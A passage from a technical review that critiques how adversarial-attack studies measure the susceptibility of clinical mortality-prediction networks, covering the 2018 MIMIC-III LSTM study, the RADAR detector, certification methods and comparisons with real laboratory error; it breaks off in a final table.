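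The published figures suggest that extreme patients also strongly affect the real scores. The 0-to-1 scores of all 19 measurements add up to 4.99. On one reading of the headline figures, a typical adversarial example changes about 27 values by less than 0.02 on average, so the GAP values would add up to at most about 0.54. The largest change in a cell would then be around nine times the typical one. This estimate is rough because the figure of 27 comes from patients whose predictions took only small changes to flip.

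The score also tends to grow with the number of patients, because adding patients can raise a maximum but never lower it. GAP and GPP, by contrast, stabilize as the cohort grows. Going by the approximate counts in the previous section, each fold held about 5,700 correctly classified survivors and 670 correctly classified deaths. If one patient in a thousand needs an unusually large change in some cell, the group of survivors has a 99.7% chance of including such a patient, and the group of deaths has about a 49% chance. Two hospitals with the same kinds of patients and the same network could therefore get different scores just because one is bigger. The spread across folds does not show this, because the folds are all the same size.

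### Harder to flip, higher score

A more basic problem is that larger changes raise the score, even though a prediction is harder to flip if it takes a larger change. Suppose the attack flips the predictions for 20 patients out of 100 by changing only measurement C, by 0.02 each, and for another 20 by changing only measurement D, by 0.20 each. An error of 2% of C's range is enough to flip a prediction, while D would have to be wrong by 20% of its range. C therefore needs closer monitoring, but its score is 0.004 and D's is 0.04.

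Replacing the score with GAP would not help, because GAP gives the same two numbers as the score here. A more useful figure would be the share of patients whose prediction flips when a single measurement changes by at most a fixed amount. At a limit of 0.05, that share is 20% for C and zero for D.

The paper's interpretation of GMP conflicts with its score. Sun and colleagues note that patients far from the decision boundary need larger perturbations, and they take many high GMP values in a grid as a sign that the classifier is certain of its predictions. (A maximum is a poor guide to certainty in general, since it describes only the most extreme patient in each cell.) Yet the score multiplies GPP by GMP, so a classifier that is more certain by this measure is scored as more susceptible.

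Comparing the two directions of attack shows the effect in the study's own results. The 1-to-0 scores add up to 9.13 and the 0-to-1 scores to 4.99, even though predictions of death were harder to flip. The 1-to-0 group had fewer patients, which would, if anything, have lowered its maxima. Reading the totals as measures of fragility would therefore suggest, contrary to the attack results, that predictions of death are the more fragile.

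Within a single patient, the size of a change is informative because an attack with an L1 penalty puts most of its change where the score is steepest. Combining patients is a problem because they start at different distances from the boundary. Dividing each patient's perturbation by its total L1 size before averaging would remove much of the effect of those differences and show what share of the change usually falls on each measurement.

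### What a low score means

The group suggests that clinicians look for cold spots in the GPP grid, the cells that the attack rarely changed, and treat the measurements there as more robust. They use hot spots in the GAP grid to identify susceptible measurements. A cold spot in the GAP grid does not rule out susceptibility, because a small average change may still be enough to flip predictions.

The advice about GPP is risky. An attack designed to change few values will alter the most effective measurement and not the second most effective. In a linear model where creatinine has a weight of 2, lactate has a weight of 1.9, and every patient starts 0.6 from the boundary, the smallest L1 change is always a change of 0.30 in creatinine. Creatinine therefore has a GPP of 100% and lactate a GPP of zero. But an error of 0.316 in lactate alone would also flip every prediction, so lactate is almost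 as dangerous as creatinine despite its susceptibility score of zero.

Among patients with an adversarial example, GPP is the share whose example changes a given cell. The paper describes it as the probability that a perturbation at a given time would lead to misclassification, but GPP counts only examples that did cause misclassification. Measuring how often an error in lactate would flip a prediction would require an attack restricted to lactate.

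### Why the last hours stand out

In most measurements, the attack concentrated on the last few hours, as it did in the two example patients. One explanation is that the LSTM retains less information from earlier hours. Another may be that a patient's latest results best predict survival. But two features of the method would produce a similar pattern even if the early hours were just as informative.

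The attack follows the slopes of the network's score, but these slopes can miss early inputs that the network uses. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with artificial data in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Each example was a grid of random noise, 100 features by 100 steps, in which a single block carried information about the class. They used a similarity measure from 0 to 1 to compare the data with the network's saliency map, which shows the absolute slope for every input.

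With the block between steps 30 and 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of examples correctly, so it must have used the block, but the similarity was 0.000. With the block in the last 30 steps, the similarity was 0.019. A modified LSTM that could look back directly at earlier inputs had similarities between 0.103 and 0.124 wherever the block was. When the block was in the first 30 steps, the ordinary LSTM's accuracy was only 53.4%, close to guessing, so in that case it had failed to use the early data.

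The 2018 attack has this bias too, and its shrinkage step probably makes it stronger. An early value with a tiny slope never passes the threshold, so the attack never tests a larger change there. The late hot spots are still good evidence about small errors, because a small error barely moves the score where the slope is tiny. But they are weak evidence that early results contain little information or that a large early mistake would be harmless.

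Padding adds to the effect. The median record is 32 hours long, so at least half of the grids contain only filler in the first 16 hours. The paper calls this filler a masking value, which usually means that the network skips those hours. If so, a gradient-based attack would leave them unchanged.

If so, GPP in those hours can't go much above 50%, however susceptible the real values are. Suppose at every hour the attack changes sodium in 10% of the patients who have data. GPP is then 10% at hour 48, when everyone has data, but 5% or less at hour 10, when at most half do. GMP will also tend to be lower in the early hours, since fewer patients can supply the maximum. Dividing by the number of patients with data at each hour would correct GPP, but the early scores would still cover only patients with longer records, who may differ from the rest.

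### Values that nobody measured

Even in the hours after the padding, a susceptible cell may not contain a measurement. *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) describes software for turning MIMIC-III into hourly tables, and notes that hospitals may run blood tests no more often than every few hours. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) reports that more than 90.6% of the values were missing in an hourly table of 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the same database.

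The 2018 study uses 19 common measurements, so its grids should have fewer gaps. But if each of the 13 laboratory tests were run every six hours, 40 of its 48 hourly values would be substitutes. Across all 13 tests, that is 520 of the grid's 912 values, or 57%.

The patient averages that fill these gaps are crude estimates. In *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series*, Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues (2026) hid known laboratory results in MIMIC-III and compared ways of recovering them. Filling in an average gave an error of 0.300, scaled by each test's range. Drawing a straight line between the neighbouring results gave 0.243, and the group's own model gave 0.193.

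An average over the whole record also uses results from later hours. The sodium value at hour 10 may depend on a test at hour 40, so the early part of the grid contains information that no clinician had at the time.

Filling with averages also makes an attack on an untested hour look like an unusual blood test result in the network's input. All the untested hours hold the same number, so the record normally departs from that number only where somebody ran a test. The score counts the attack's change as susceptibility at that hour, although there was no measurement there that could have been wrong.

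An apparent extra test may matter whatever its result, because doctors order tests for a reason. Mehdizavareh and colleagues give the example of doctors repeating a creatinine test when they suspect that a patient's kidneys are getting worse. When the researchers trained a version of their model that treated test results and timing as unrelated, its error rose from 0.193 to 0.238. Timing and results are therefore linked, and a network trained on filled grids could learn part of that link from the points where the filled-in values change.

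*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* uses a representation that would make the problem easier to handle. For each measurement, it carries the last result forward and adds two inputs that show whether anyone took the measurement in that hour and how long it has been since the last one. An attack on such a record could change only real results and then recompute the values carried forward from them. GPP would then count changes to real measurements.

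The interquartile rule for outliers may have affected the rankings too. If the middle half of creatinine results lay between 0.7 and 1.5 mg/dL, for example, the rule would remove everything above 2.7, a level that many patients with kidney failure exceed. Wang and colleagues instead used limits that clinical experts helped set. They replaced only 0.05% of measurements with the nearest valid value and discarded another 0.008%.

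Creatinine has the highest 1-to-0 score, making it the most susceptible measurement in that direction, and the network may have seldom seen its most alarming values. This might also help explain why lowering creatinine pushed one patient's prediction towards death, although that cannot be checked from the study.

### Using the scores to schedule tests

Sun and colleagues propose that hospitals use the scores to decide how often to run laboratory tests. Monitors record vital signs continuously, but blood tests are expensive, particularly over a long stay. A clinician would get a first prediction when the patient arrives, use the ranking of measurements to judge how far to trust it, and use the hourly scores to decide when and how often to repeat each test. The hospital would save money on tests that hardly affect the prediction. The study did not try this schedule.

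The hourly scores are hard to use in this way because the hours are counted back from the end of each patient's record. Hour 48 is the last hour of the record, which apparently means the end of the stay. A patient's first hour is therefore hour 29 of the grid if they stay 20 hours, but hour 1 if they stay 48. When a patient arrives, nobody knows when the record will end, so nobody can tell which column of the grid the next hour corresponds to.

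Laboratories also run many of these tests together. The comprehensive metabolic panel, the paper's example of a costly test, returns eight of the study's thirteen laboratory measurements from one blood sample. Sodium ranks first in 0-to-1 attacks and calcium fourteenth, but both are on the panel, so a hospital saves little by measuring them on different schedules.

The ranking could also lead doctors to skip a test they need. For patients whom the network expects to survive, lactate ranks sixteenth of 19, so the schedule would rarely include it. Doctors often measure lactate because a rise can be an early sign of shock. A test is most useful when the true value may have changed and the result could change the treatment, but the susceptibility score doesn't measure either of these things. The score is also calculated for the cohort, so everyone with the same predicted label would get the same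 schedule.

### Looking for patterns over time

The cohort scores treat each hour separately and use absolute changes, so they discard the direction of a change. This matters for sodium because, in the two example patients, the effect of a high value reversed between the earlier hours and the last one. The cumulative score adds the sizes of the two effects.

In *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) look for patterns that extend over time. Their attack, TSAttack, uses the temporal structure of a patient's record to build adversarial examples. They then use these examples to find susceptible temporal patterns in that record, aiming to help monitor patients as their condition changes. They report better performance in adversarial settings in experiments on MIMIC-III.

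Searching for patterns in one patient at a time suits a measurement like sodium and avoids taking a maximum over thousands of other patients, but infrequent blood tests still limit this approach. If a laboratory measures sodium every six hours, a pattern between hours 38 and 44 is based on one or two actual measurements.

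## The RADAR study, measuring the same records with other attacks

In *RADAR* (2020), Wang, Tang and colleagues ran five attacks on one mortality classifier, using records that Sun and colleagues had prepared from MIMIC-III. They mainly wanted to detect altered records, but they kept the network and data the same across attacks, so their results also show how much a measured distance depends on the attack.

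The dataset has 33,521 records, including 3,177 from patients who died. The 2018 study had 37,559 and 4,153, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their network is an LSTM with the same layout as the 2018 one, but it has lower recall (0.70 against 0.81) and higher precision (0.54 against 0.41).

The RADAR network's AUC is 0.812 and the 2018 network's is 0.909, but the figures may not be comparable. An AUC computed from predicted labels instead of probabilities equals the average of recall and specificity (the share of survivors whom the network predicts to survive). RADAR's other published figures give an average between 0.81 and 0.82, almost exactly its reported AUC, so that AUC may have been computed from labels. For the 2018 network, the average would be about 0.83, well below the reported 0.909. The RADAR network may therefore rank patients better than 0.812 suggests.

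The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce unaltered records. It flags a record if the reproduction differs too much from the original, if the classifier's output changes too much between the two, or if the classifier is too uncertain about the reproduction. With thresholds that let 95% of unaltered records pass, it caught more than 90% of altered ones.

### The added term

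The attack minimises the 2018 objective with one more term:

gap + α × size − β × N(x | x′, I)

Here x is the original record, x′ is the altered one, and the size is either L1 or L∞. N is the density at x of a normal distribution centred on x′, with a variance of 1 for each value. Wang and colleagues added it to make altered records follow the same distribution as real ones. But the formula involves no other patients. For 912 values, it is

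N = (2π)^(−456) × exp(−½ × (L2 size)²)

so it depends only on the L2 distance between the altered record and the same patient's original. It keeps the altered record near that patient's real one, but it can't tell a plausible set of blood results from an impossible one.

The constant in front is about 10^(−364), which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the group presumably used the logarithm of N. The term would then be a penalty on the squared L2 size. Combined with the L1 penalty, it would give the elastic-net objective of Chen and colleagues, whose attack the 2018 study had adapted.

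### Distances at the first flip

The table gives average distances for records whose label the attack changed. The search stops as soon as the label changes. KL divergence compares the whole set of altered records with the set of originals, and is lower when the sets are more alike.

| Attack | L1 size | L∞ size | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distance penalty | 3.672 | 0.427 | 6.521 |
| L1 penalty, as in 2018 | 0.815 | 0.138 | 0.736 |
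| L∞ penalty | 0.920 | 0.131 | 0.817 |
| L1 penalty and added term | 0.524 | 0.129 | 0.811 |
| L∞ penalty and added term | 0.792 | 0.119 | 0.735 |

The average L1 distance is seven times as large with the first attack as with the fourth, so a reader who saw only the first row would greatly overestimate the classifier's robustness.

The 2018-style attack also did not find the smallest L1 change for every patient. Two other attacks achieved a smaller L1 size on the same patients, including one that penalised L∞ instead. The 2018-style attack's average L1 size is 56% above the lowest average. Similarly, an attack with an L1 penalty achieved a smaller L∞ size than the L∞ attack.

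The overshoot left by early stopping is a likely reason, and a penalty on squared changes may reduce it by limiting the largest changes. The penalty weight may matter too. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 for every patient, while Sun and colleagues tried several weights per patient and kept the best result. The full 2018 method would therefore probably have given a result below 0.815.

The added term did not always make the records more realistic. With the L1 penalty, it raised the KL divergence from 0.736 to 0.811, so the attack with the shortest L1 distance left the altered records, as a group, less like the originals.

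Each attack distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, so a study that runs several attacks should keep the smallest distance for each patient. A score for individual patients depends more on their order than on the average distance, so the study should also check whether the attacks rank patients in the same order, which can't be determined from the published averages.

### What a certified lower bound would add

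Suppose an attack flips patient A's prediction with a change of 0.12 and patient B's with a change of 0.30. B's prediction could still be easier to flip, because the attack might have missed a change of 0.05 that flips it. If a certification method proves that no change below 0.13 can flip B's prediction, then A's is easier to flip.

For LSTMs, Ko and colleagues find such a bound by trying different sizes of change. For each size, they compute the lowest score the current label could get and the highest score any other label could get. They increase the size as long as the current label's lowest score is above the others' highest. On a server with 16 graphics processors, this took about four hours for 1,000 inputs with 4 time steps, and a day for 1,000 inputs with 14 time steps.

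The results get weaker as sequences get longer. Lin and Hong tested LSTMs with up to 32 units and 7 steps on 50 handwritten digits. With 32 units and one step, their basic method failed at some tested perturbation size on 16 of the digits. With 7 steps it failed on all 50, and their refinement succeeded on only 8 of them at the size where the basic method had failed. A failure doesn't show whether the prediction can be flipped. The clinical network is larger than any they tested, with 128 units and 48 steps.

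Another approach bounds the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the gap is 0.6 and the constant is 3, no change below 0.2 can flip the label. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) reports bounds within 1% of the largest rate found by testing on short sequences, and within about 30% on long ones. However, if the same constant is used for every patient, the resulting distances rank patients exactly as their scores do.

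Exact answers are possible for very small networks. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, checked two networks that help detect faults in satellites. Each has one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units, so the solver always either proves that the label can't change within given limits or returns a counterexample. But the networks' inputs are histograms computed from the time series, and the researchers could not verify the step that computes them.

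A larger model can get a guarantee if its owner changes how it makes predictions. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Fortifying Time Series* for anomaly detectors, which score each stretch of data and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold. They add random noise to each of 1,000 copies of the input and use the median score. A theorem limits how far that median can move when the input changes. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 90% of the scores are above the threshold, no change with an L2 size below 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 can cancel the alarm (leaving aside sampling error).

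The group then converts this radius into dynamic time warping distance, which compares two series after letting parts of them shift or stretch in time. In a hospital, that would suit a blood result entered an hour late, which can appear as a large change on a time grid. On one data set of water measurements, a detector had a non-zero guarantee for 99% of inputs, with an average radius of 0.189. A different detector, tested on another data set, had one for only 11%.

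The guarantee covers the noise-averaged detector, not the original, and averaging can make detection much worse. On credit-card data, one detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.192 to 0.003, while 99.9% of inputs had a guarantee. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) applies the same kind of smoothing to classifiers, with guarantees for perturbations measured by the L2 norm.

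For a patient grid, noise of 0.5 would be half of each measurement's range. Noise of 0.05 is more tolerable, but even if the classifier gave all 1,000 noisy copies the same prediction, the certified L2 size would be only about 0.12 at 99.9% confidence. That is slightly less than the average largest single change in most of RADAR's attacks, so the guarantee might still be useful, but only for patients whose noisy copies almost all get the same prediction.

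### Stopping at a flip or at a fixed size

Wang and colleagues used two stopping rules. For the distances above, the search ended when the label changed. For the comparisons of success and detection rates, it ended when the perturbation exceeded a limit, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in the detector tests. They don't say which measure of size the limits refer to, but it is probably not L∞, because a value between 0 and 1 can't move by more than 1 without leaving that range.

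The first rule gives a distance for each patient whose prediction flips, and the second gives the share of patients whose predictions flip at each limit. The distances contain more information, because counting those below any limit gives the success rate at that limit, but a success rate of 40% doesn't identify the patients in the 40%. A researcher who keeps each patient's results at several limits can narrow down the distances. If a patient's prediction flips at 0.75 but not at 0.5, the attack distance is between 0.5 and 0.75.

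A fixed limit on the noise makes it harder to leave out failed attacks. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, tested a network that helps align equipment in CERN's particle collider. With noise limited to 0.06, 0.12 and 0.24 of each signal's standard deviation, the attack failed on 87%, 79% and 39% of the inputs, respectively. They call these figures optimistic estimates of robustness.

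In that study, two software packages running the same attack with the same settings at the middle limit left 79.4% and 83.8% of the predictions unchanged. The choice of which values the attack could change mattered more. When one package could also change the zeros that pad short inputs, its figure fell to 71.6%. In actual use, the classifier always has zeros there, and when the group checked the altered inputs against the real pipeline, the figure was 91.9%. An attack on patient records that changes padding could also make predictions look more fragile than they are.

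### Failed attacks

RADAR's average distances leave out every record that the attack failed to flip. These records are probably harder to flip, so the averages understate the average distance across all patients. They can also make a weak attack look better than it is, as in this invented example with five patients and a size limit of 1.5.

| | Stronger attack | Weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
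| Patient 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Patient 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Patient 4 | 0.9 | no flip |
| Patient 5 | 1.4 | no flip |
| Average of successes | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Median of all five | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The weaker attack does worse on every patient but has the shorter average, because it fails on the two hardest.

The published table does not give the number of successes behind each average. But in the comparison with size limits, the attacks with the added term succeeded more often than those without it in every case. Their shorter distances are therefore unlikely to come only from leaving out patients whose predictions were harder to flip.

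It is better to treat a failure as a censored distance, one known only to exceed the point where the search stopped. Medical researchers treat survival times this way when a patient is still alive at the end of a study. If every search runs to the same limit and more than half of the attacks succeed, the median can be computed as usual. In the example, counting each failure as exactly 1.5 gives a minimum for the average, which is 0.96 for the weaker attack.

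If searches stop at different sizes of change, the Kaplan–Meier method can estimate the share of predictions still unflipped at each size. Suppose three predictions flip at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the searches for two others end without a flip at 0.6 and 1.5. After the flip at 0.4, four of the five predictions remain unflipped, or 80%. One search ends at 0.6, so three predictions are left when the next flip comes at 0.8, and the estimate falls to 80% × 2/3 = 53%. After the flip at 1.2, it is 27%. Leaving out the two searches that found no flip would suggest that every prediction flips by 1.2.

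The method assumes that stopping early is unrelated to how hard a prediction is to flip. Iteration limits probably break this assumption, because a search moves slowly where the network's score is nearly flat. A search whose penalty is too strong ends at size zero, which gives no information about the distance. Running every search to a common size limit, and retrying with other settings when one stalls, is safer. Even then, the censored value is a lower bound only on the distance this attack would find, and only a certificate can give a lower bound on the true distance.

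### Late hours and predicted deaths

Two patterns from 2018 recur. With the L∞ penalty and the added term, most of the average change falls in the most recent hours, although padding may again contribute. Turning a prediction of death into one of survival also takes more change than the reverse.

Wang and colleagues attribute the second pattern to class imbalance. They argue that a classifier trained on data with few deaths is highly confident when it does predict one, so flipping that prediction takes a larger change to the patient's record.

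This explanation is doubtful because Sun and colleagues found the same asymmetry after training on equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Imbalance should also have the opposite effect if the network's probabilities are accurate. Going from equal numbers to RADAR's 3,177 deaths and 30,344 survivors lowers every patient's z, the death score minus the survival score, by about 2.26, which moves predicted deaths closer to the boundary and predicted survivors further from it.

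Another possibility, which neither study tests, is that a dying patient's record usually contains several abnormal results. An attack may have to make many of them look normal before the model predicts survival, whereas one alarming value in an otherwise normal record may be enough to make it predict death.

### Other kinds of clinical model

Both studies used the same kind of LSTM, so they can't show whether these patterns hold for other models. Many newer clinical models are transformers, which can use any earlier hour directly instead of carrying a memory forward. Changes might therefore be less concentrated in the last hours for these models. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reproduced an intensive-care benchmark in which a transformer was the best model for predicting circulatory failure, and then improved on it with a much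 smaller one.

Earlier comparisons do not give a clear ranking of architectures. *ReLATE+* (2025) cites one study that found recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, highly susceptible to attack, and another that found the same of convolutional networks and a nearest-neighbour method.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2018 or RADAR distance measurements on a transformer that reads patient records. The closest recent work is *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care* (2025), which randomly corrupted 5% to 20% of the structured data given to a transformer that reads both clinical notes and structured records. The transformer did better than the alternatives at every level of corruption.

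Random corruption is a much milder test than an attack. In the linear example from the first section, with 912 weights of 0.05 and a score 0.6 from the boundary, moving every value by 0.013 in the right direction flips the label. If each value instead moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. The score then typically moves by 0.05 × √912, or about 1.5, times the size of each change, so each change has to be about 0.4, thirty times as large, to flip the label. A model can therefore do well under random corruption and still have very short adversarial distances.

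### Changing how measurements go together

Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, define a small change in a different way. Their attack tries to keep each measurement's distribution across all patients the same while breaking the links between measurements. It needs only the model's predictions (black-box access) and works as follows:

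1. For each input, make a histogram of its values across the data set.
2. Choose a fixed number of inputs at random for one patient.
3. Replace each chosen value with a random draw from that input's histogram.
4. Stop if the label changes. Otherwise draw again, up to 100 times.

The RADAR study attacked six models, one of which predicts death in intensive care from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. This model is an ordinary feed-forward network whose inputs are averages over 24 hours, so they don't include the order of events. The attack changed only continuous measurements, between 1 and 33 of the 153 inputs. At settings that flipped many predictions, the distributions of individual measurements stayed close to the originals.

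For one patient, however, such a change can be very large. The attack may replace a heart rate of 70 with 140, which is "small" only in the sense that other patients have heart rates of 140. It can also produce impossible records, because it draws the model's systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure inputs separately and can put the mean above the systolic value. A flip of this kind shows that the prediction depends on the combination of measurements, but it gives no distance to compare with RADAR's.

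The main result for each model is the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack flips. Allowing 100 random draws per input can make this ratio high even when few draws cause a flip. If 2% of draws would flip a patient's prediction, the chance of at least one flip in 100 draws is 87%. For an individual patient, the share of draws that flip the prediction would be more informative, and measuring it only requires continuing to draw after the first flip.

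## Whether an easily flipped prediction is likely to be wrong

Sun and colleagues warned that small errors in creatinine, PaCO2 and sodium could undermine the mortality predictions for their two example patients. They did not check whether laboratories make errors as large as their attack needed. They also could not find out whether easily flipped predictions tend to be wrong, because they attacked only correct ones. If the record contains no errors, an easily flipped prediction may well be right.

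### A change of 0.15 in clinical units

More than half of the attacks that flipped a prediction from 0 to 1 needed no change as large as 0.15 in any value, on a scale where each measurement runs from 0 to 1. The 2018 paper does not give the range of each measurement, but *Chain-of-Influence* (2025) lists quartiles for 65,366 patients in MIMIC-IV, the later database from the same hospital. The middle half of the sodium results lay between 135 and 141 mmol/L, and the middle half of the creatinine results between 0.7 and 1.5 mg/dL.

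With those quartiles, the 2018 outlier rule would keep sodium values from 126 to 150, so a change of 0.15 is 3.6 mmol/L. It would keep creatinine values up to 2.7 mg/dL, and creatinine can't be negative, so a change of 0.15 is at most about 0.4 mg/dL.

These conversions are rough, and the sodium figure could be badly wrong because the group in the 2018 study rescaled the data after padding the short records. If they padded with 0 and included those values in the rescaling, the sodium scale would run from 0 to 150, and a change of 0.15 would be 22.5 mmol/L, which is a large error. The creatinine scale would hardly change.

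The table compares the two changes with several yardsticks, for a patient with typical results.

| | Sodium, at 138 mmol/L | Creatinine, at 1.0 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Change of 0.15 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| US limit for acceptable error | 4 | 0.2 |
| Typical scatter when a laboratory repeats a test | 0.3 or less | about 0.03 |
| Normal variation within a person (standard deviation) | 0.7 to 1.8 | 0.04 |
| Unusual difference between two results in a stable person | more than 2 to 5 | more than 0.14 to 0.16 |

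US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, limit how far a laboratory's result can be from the target value when it measures the samples that an outside programme regularly sends. The limit for creatinine is 0.2 mg/dL or 10%, whichever is greater, and the limit for PaCO2 is 5 mm Hg or 8%, whichever is greater. Most errors are much smaller than these limits.

*Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring* (Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much two creatinine results from the same person must differ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In 22 months of quality-control results from 29 Malaysian laboratories, the typical scatter was 3.5% at a low concentration and 2.7% at a higher one. Combined with normal within-person variation of 4.4%, this gives a required difference of 14% to 16%.

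Estimates for sodium vary more. *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules* gives a within-person variation of 0.5%, from a European database. In *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood*, Sufrate-Vergara, Moreno-Parro and colleagues (2026) took weekly samples for 12 weeks and found 1.0% in healthy people and 1.3% in dialysis patients. The last row of the table applies the same formula to 0.5% and 1.3%, leaving out the laboratory's measurement variation, which is tiny for sodium.

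A sodium error of 3.6 mmol/L is therefore within the official limit, and a dialysis patient's sodium can vary that much from week to week without anything being wrong. If such a difference flips a prediction, the prediction depends partly on when the blood was drawn. A creatinine error of 0.4 mg/dL is twice the official limit. Some laboratories would also flag it with delta checks, which compare each result with the same patient's previous one. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* describes a check with a 19% limit for creatinine, and a rise from 1.0 to 1.4 mg/dL is 40%. In intensive care, though, a rise that large may be a real change in the patient.

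Most of the changes in the 2018 study were probably much smaller than 0.15. If the published average of less than 0.02 covers only the changed values, a typical change is below about 0.5 mmol/L of sodium or 0.05 mg/dL of creatinine. Ordinary random laboratory error can produce individual changes of that size, but is much less likely to produce the whole pattern of changes at once.

### Several errors in the right directions

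Suppose that flipping a prediction takes an error of at least two standard deviations in each of creatinine, PaCO2 and sodium, each in a particular direction. If laboratory errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of each error is about 2.3%. If the errors are also independent, the chance of all three is about 1 in 85,000. The typical adversarial example in the 2018 study changed 27 values. Even if only the directions of the changes mattered, 27 independent errors would all go in the required directions about once in 134 million records.

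These figures overstate how safe the patient is. Many combinations of changes besides the one the attack found may also flip the prediction. Errors also share causes. For example, salt-free drip fluid in a blood sample can lower sodium and creatinine together, and those are two of the three changes the attack made to the first example patient. When a study fills gaps with averages, one wrong result also affects many hours.

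However, a shared error does not always help to flip the prediction. A badly calibrated instrument might read every sodium result too high. In the 2018 examples, a high value at earlier hours had the opposite effect to a high value at the last hour, so the effects of this error would partly cancel out.

For a linear classifier, the chance of a flip from random error has an exact formula. Let each value have an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and let d be the record's L2 distance from the decision boundary. Then

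chance of a flip = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With d = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the boundary is two standard deviations away and the chance is 2.3%. With σ = 0.02 it is about 3 in 10 million.

The L∞ distance has no such direct link to random error. In the earlier linear example with 912 equal weights, an attack moved the score about 30 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. With n values, the factor is at most √n.

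For an LSTM, a researcher can use simulation instead of the formula. The researcher adds realistic errors to the original test results, fills in the missing values again, runs the classifier, and repeats these steps perhaps 1,000 times. Unlike an adversarial distance alone, the share of runs in which the label changes estimates how likely laboratory error is to flip this patient's prediction.

### Attacks and random noise on brain scans

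*From Classification to Clinical Trust* (Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of worst-case and random changes on one medical classifier. The classifier uses four types of MRI scan, rather than time series, to classify a patient's brain tumour as a glioma or a meningioma.

The group used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step that moves every value by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions. The sizes of the changes are in standard deviations of the scan's brightness.

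| Size of change | Flipped by attack, all | Gliomas | Meningiomas | Flipped by random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 56.7% | 33.9% | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 74.3% | 53.7% | 98.5% | 0% |

The contrast is so sharp partly because each patient's scans contain about 8.4 million values, which makes the factor √n about 2,900. A patient grid with 912 values should show a smaller contrast.

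We therefore can't infer from the 56.7% how often scanner noise would change a diagnosis. The zeros aren't enough to establish that either. Pagonis and colleagues take them as evidence that the classifier is not generally unstable under realistic variation, but such variation includes a patient moving or a hospital using a different scanner. Those change many neighbouring values together, so their effects may not cancel out.

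The study does not quite show whether easily flipped predictions are likely to be wrong. The classifier made 19 errors on 450 test patients, and its confidence was above 0.9 in 15 of them. A doctor who reviewed only predictions with confidence of 0.9 or below would have found the other four. An attack would be valuable if it could identify the 15 high-confidence errors.

The published counts match an attack on only the 420 predictions that were both correct and more than 90% confident. A change of 0.03 flipped about 238 of these. Even if it had also flipped all 15 confident errors, only 6% of the flipped predictions would have been wrong. A change of 0.01 flipped about 29 of the correct predictions. If it had also flipped all 15 errors, 34% of the flipped predictions would have been wrong, compared with 3.4% of all the confident predictions, and a flip would be a useful warning sign. Attacking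 the 15 errors as well would have shown whether this was the case.

### Attacks presented as laboratory noise

In *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*, Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues (2026) followed 1,006 adults who had been in hospital in Moscow with COVID-19 and tried to predict who would have lasting symptoms six months later. They trained separate models for men and women and attacked the best one, a neural network that represents the data as a graph. They describe the attacks as mimicking plausible laboratory noise.

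Its average AUC was 0.589, where 0.5 is random guessing. A single-step attack of size 0.1 lowered it to 0.503. An attack that the group calls stronger, with 20 steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.3, lowered it only to 0.536.

The model's inputs are age, smoking and existing diagnoses such as asthma and diabetes. None of these is a laboratory result, so the comparison with laboratory noise does not hold. Age is the only continuous input, and 0.1 of its standard deviation is between one and two years, an error that hospitals seldom make. A diagnosis is either present or absent, so the realistic error is a missing or mistaken diagnosis, which changes the input by 1 rather than 0.1.

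Even with blood results as inputs, the attacks would have been a poor substitute for noise, because the direction of every change is chosen rather than random. The group didn't run a random control like the one in the brain-scan study, so the fall in AUC doesn't show what effect ordinary errors would have.

Starting from the original record, the "stronger" attack's 20 steps of 0.01 could move a value by at most 0.2, so it never reached its limit. It could still make every change that an attack of size 0.1 can, so its smaller effect suggests that it searched badly. The model was also only slightly better than guessing before the attack, so it had little accuracy to lose.

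### Why distance and error may go together anyway

Easily flipped predictions are probably wrong more often than others, because predictions with probabilities near the threshold tend to be both easier to flip and less accurate. A doctor can identify these predictions from their probabilities, without running an attack. In this invented example with 1,000 patients, a doctor who already has the probability learns nothing more from the distance, meaning how much a patient's data must change to flip the prediction.

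| | Short distance | Long distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain predictions | 64 wrong of 160 (40%) | 16 wrong of 40 (40%) |
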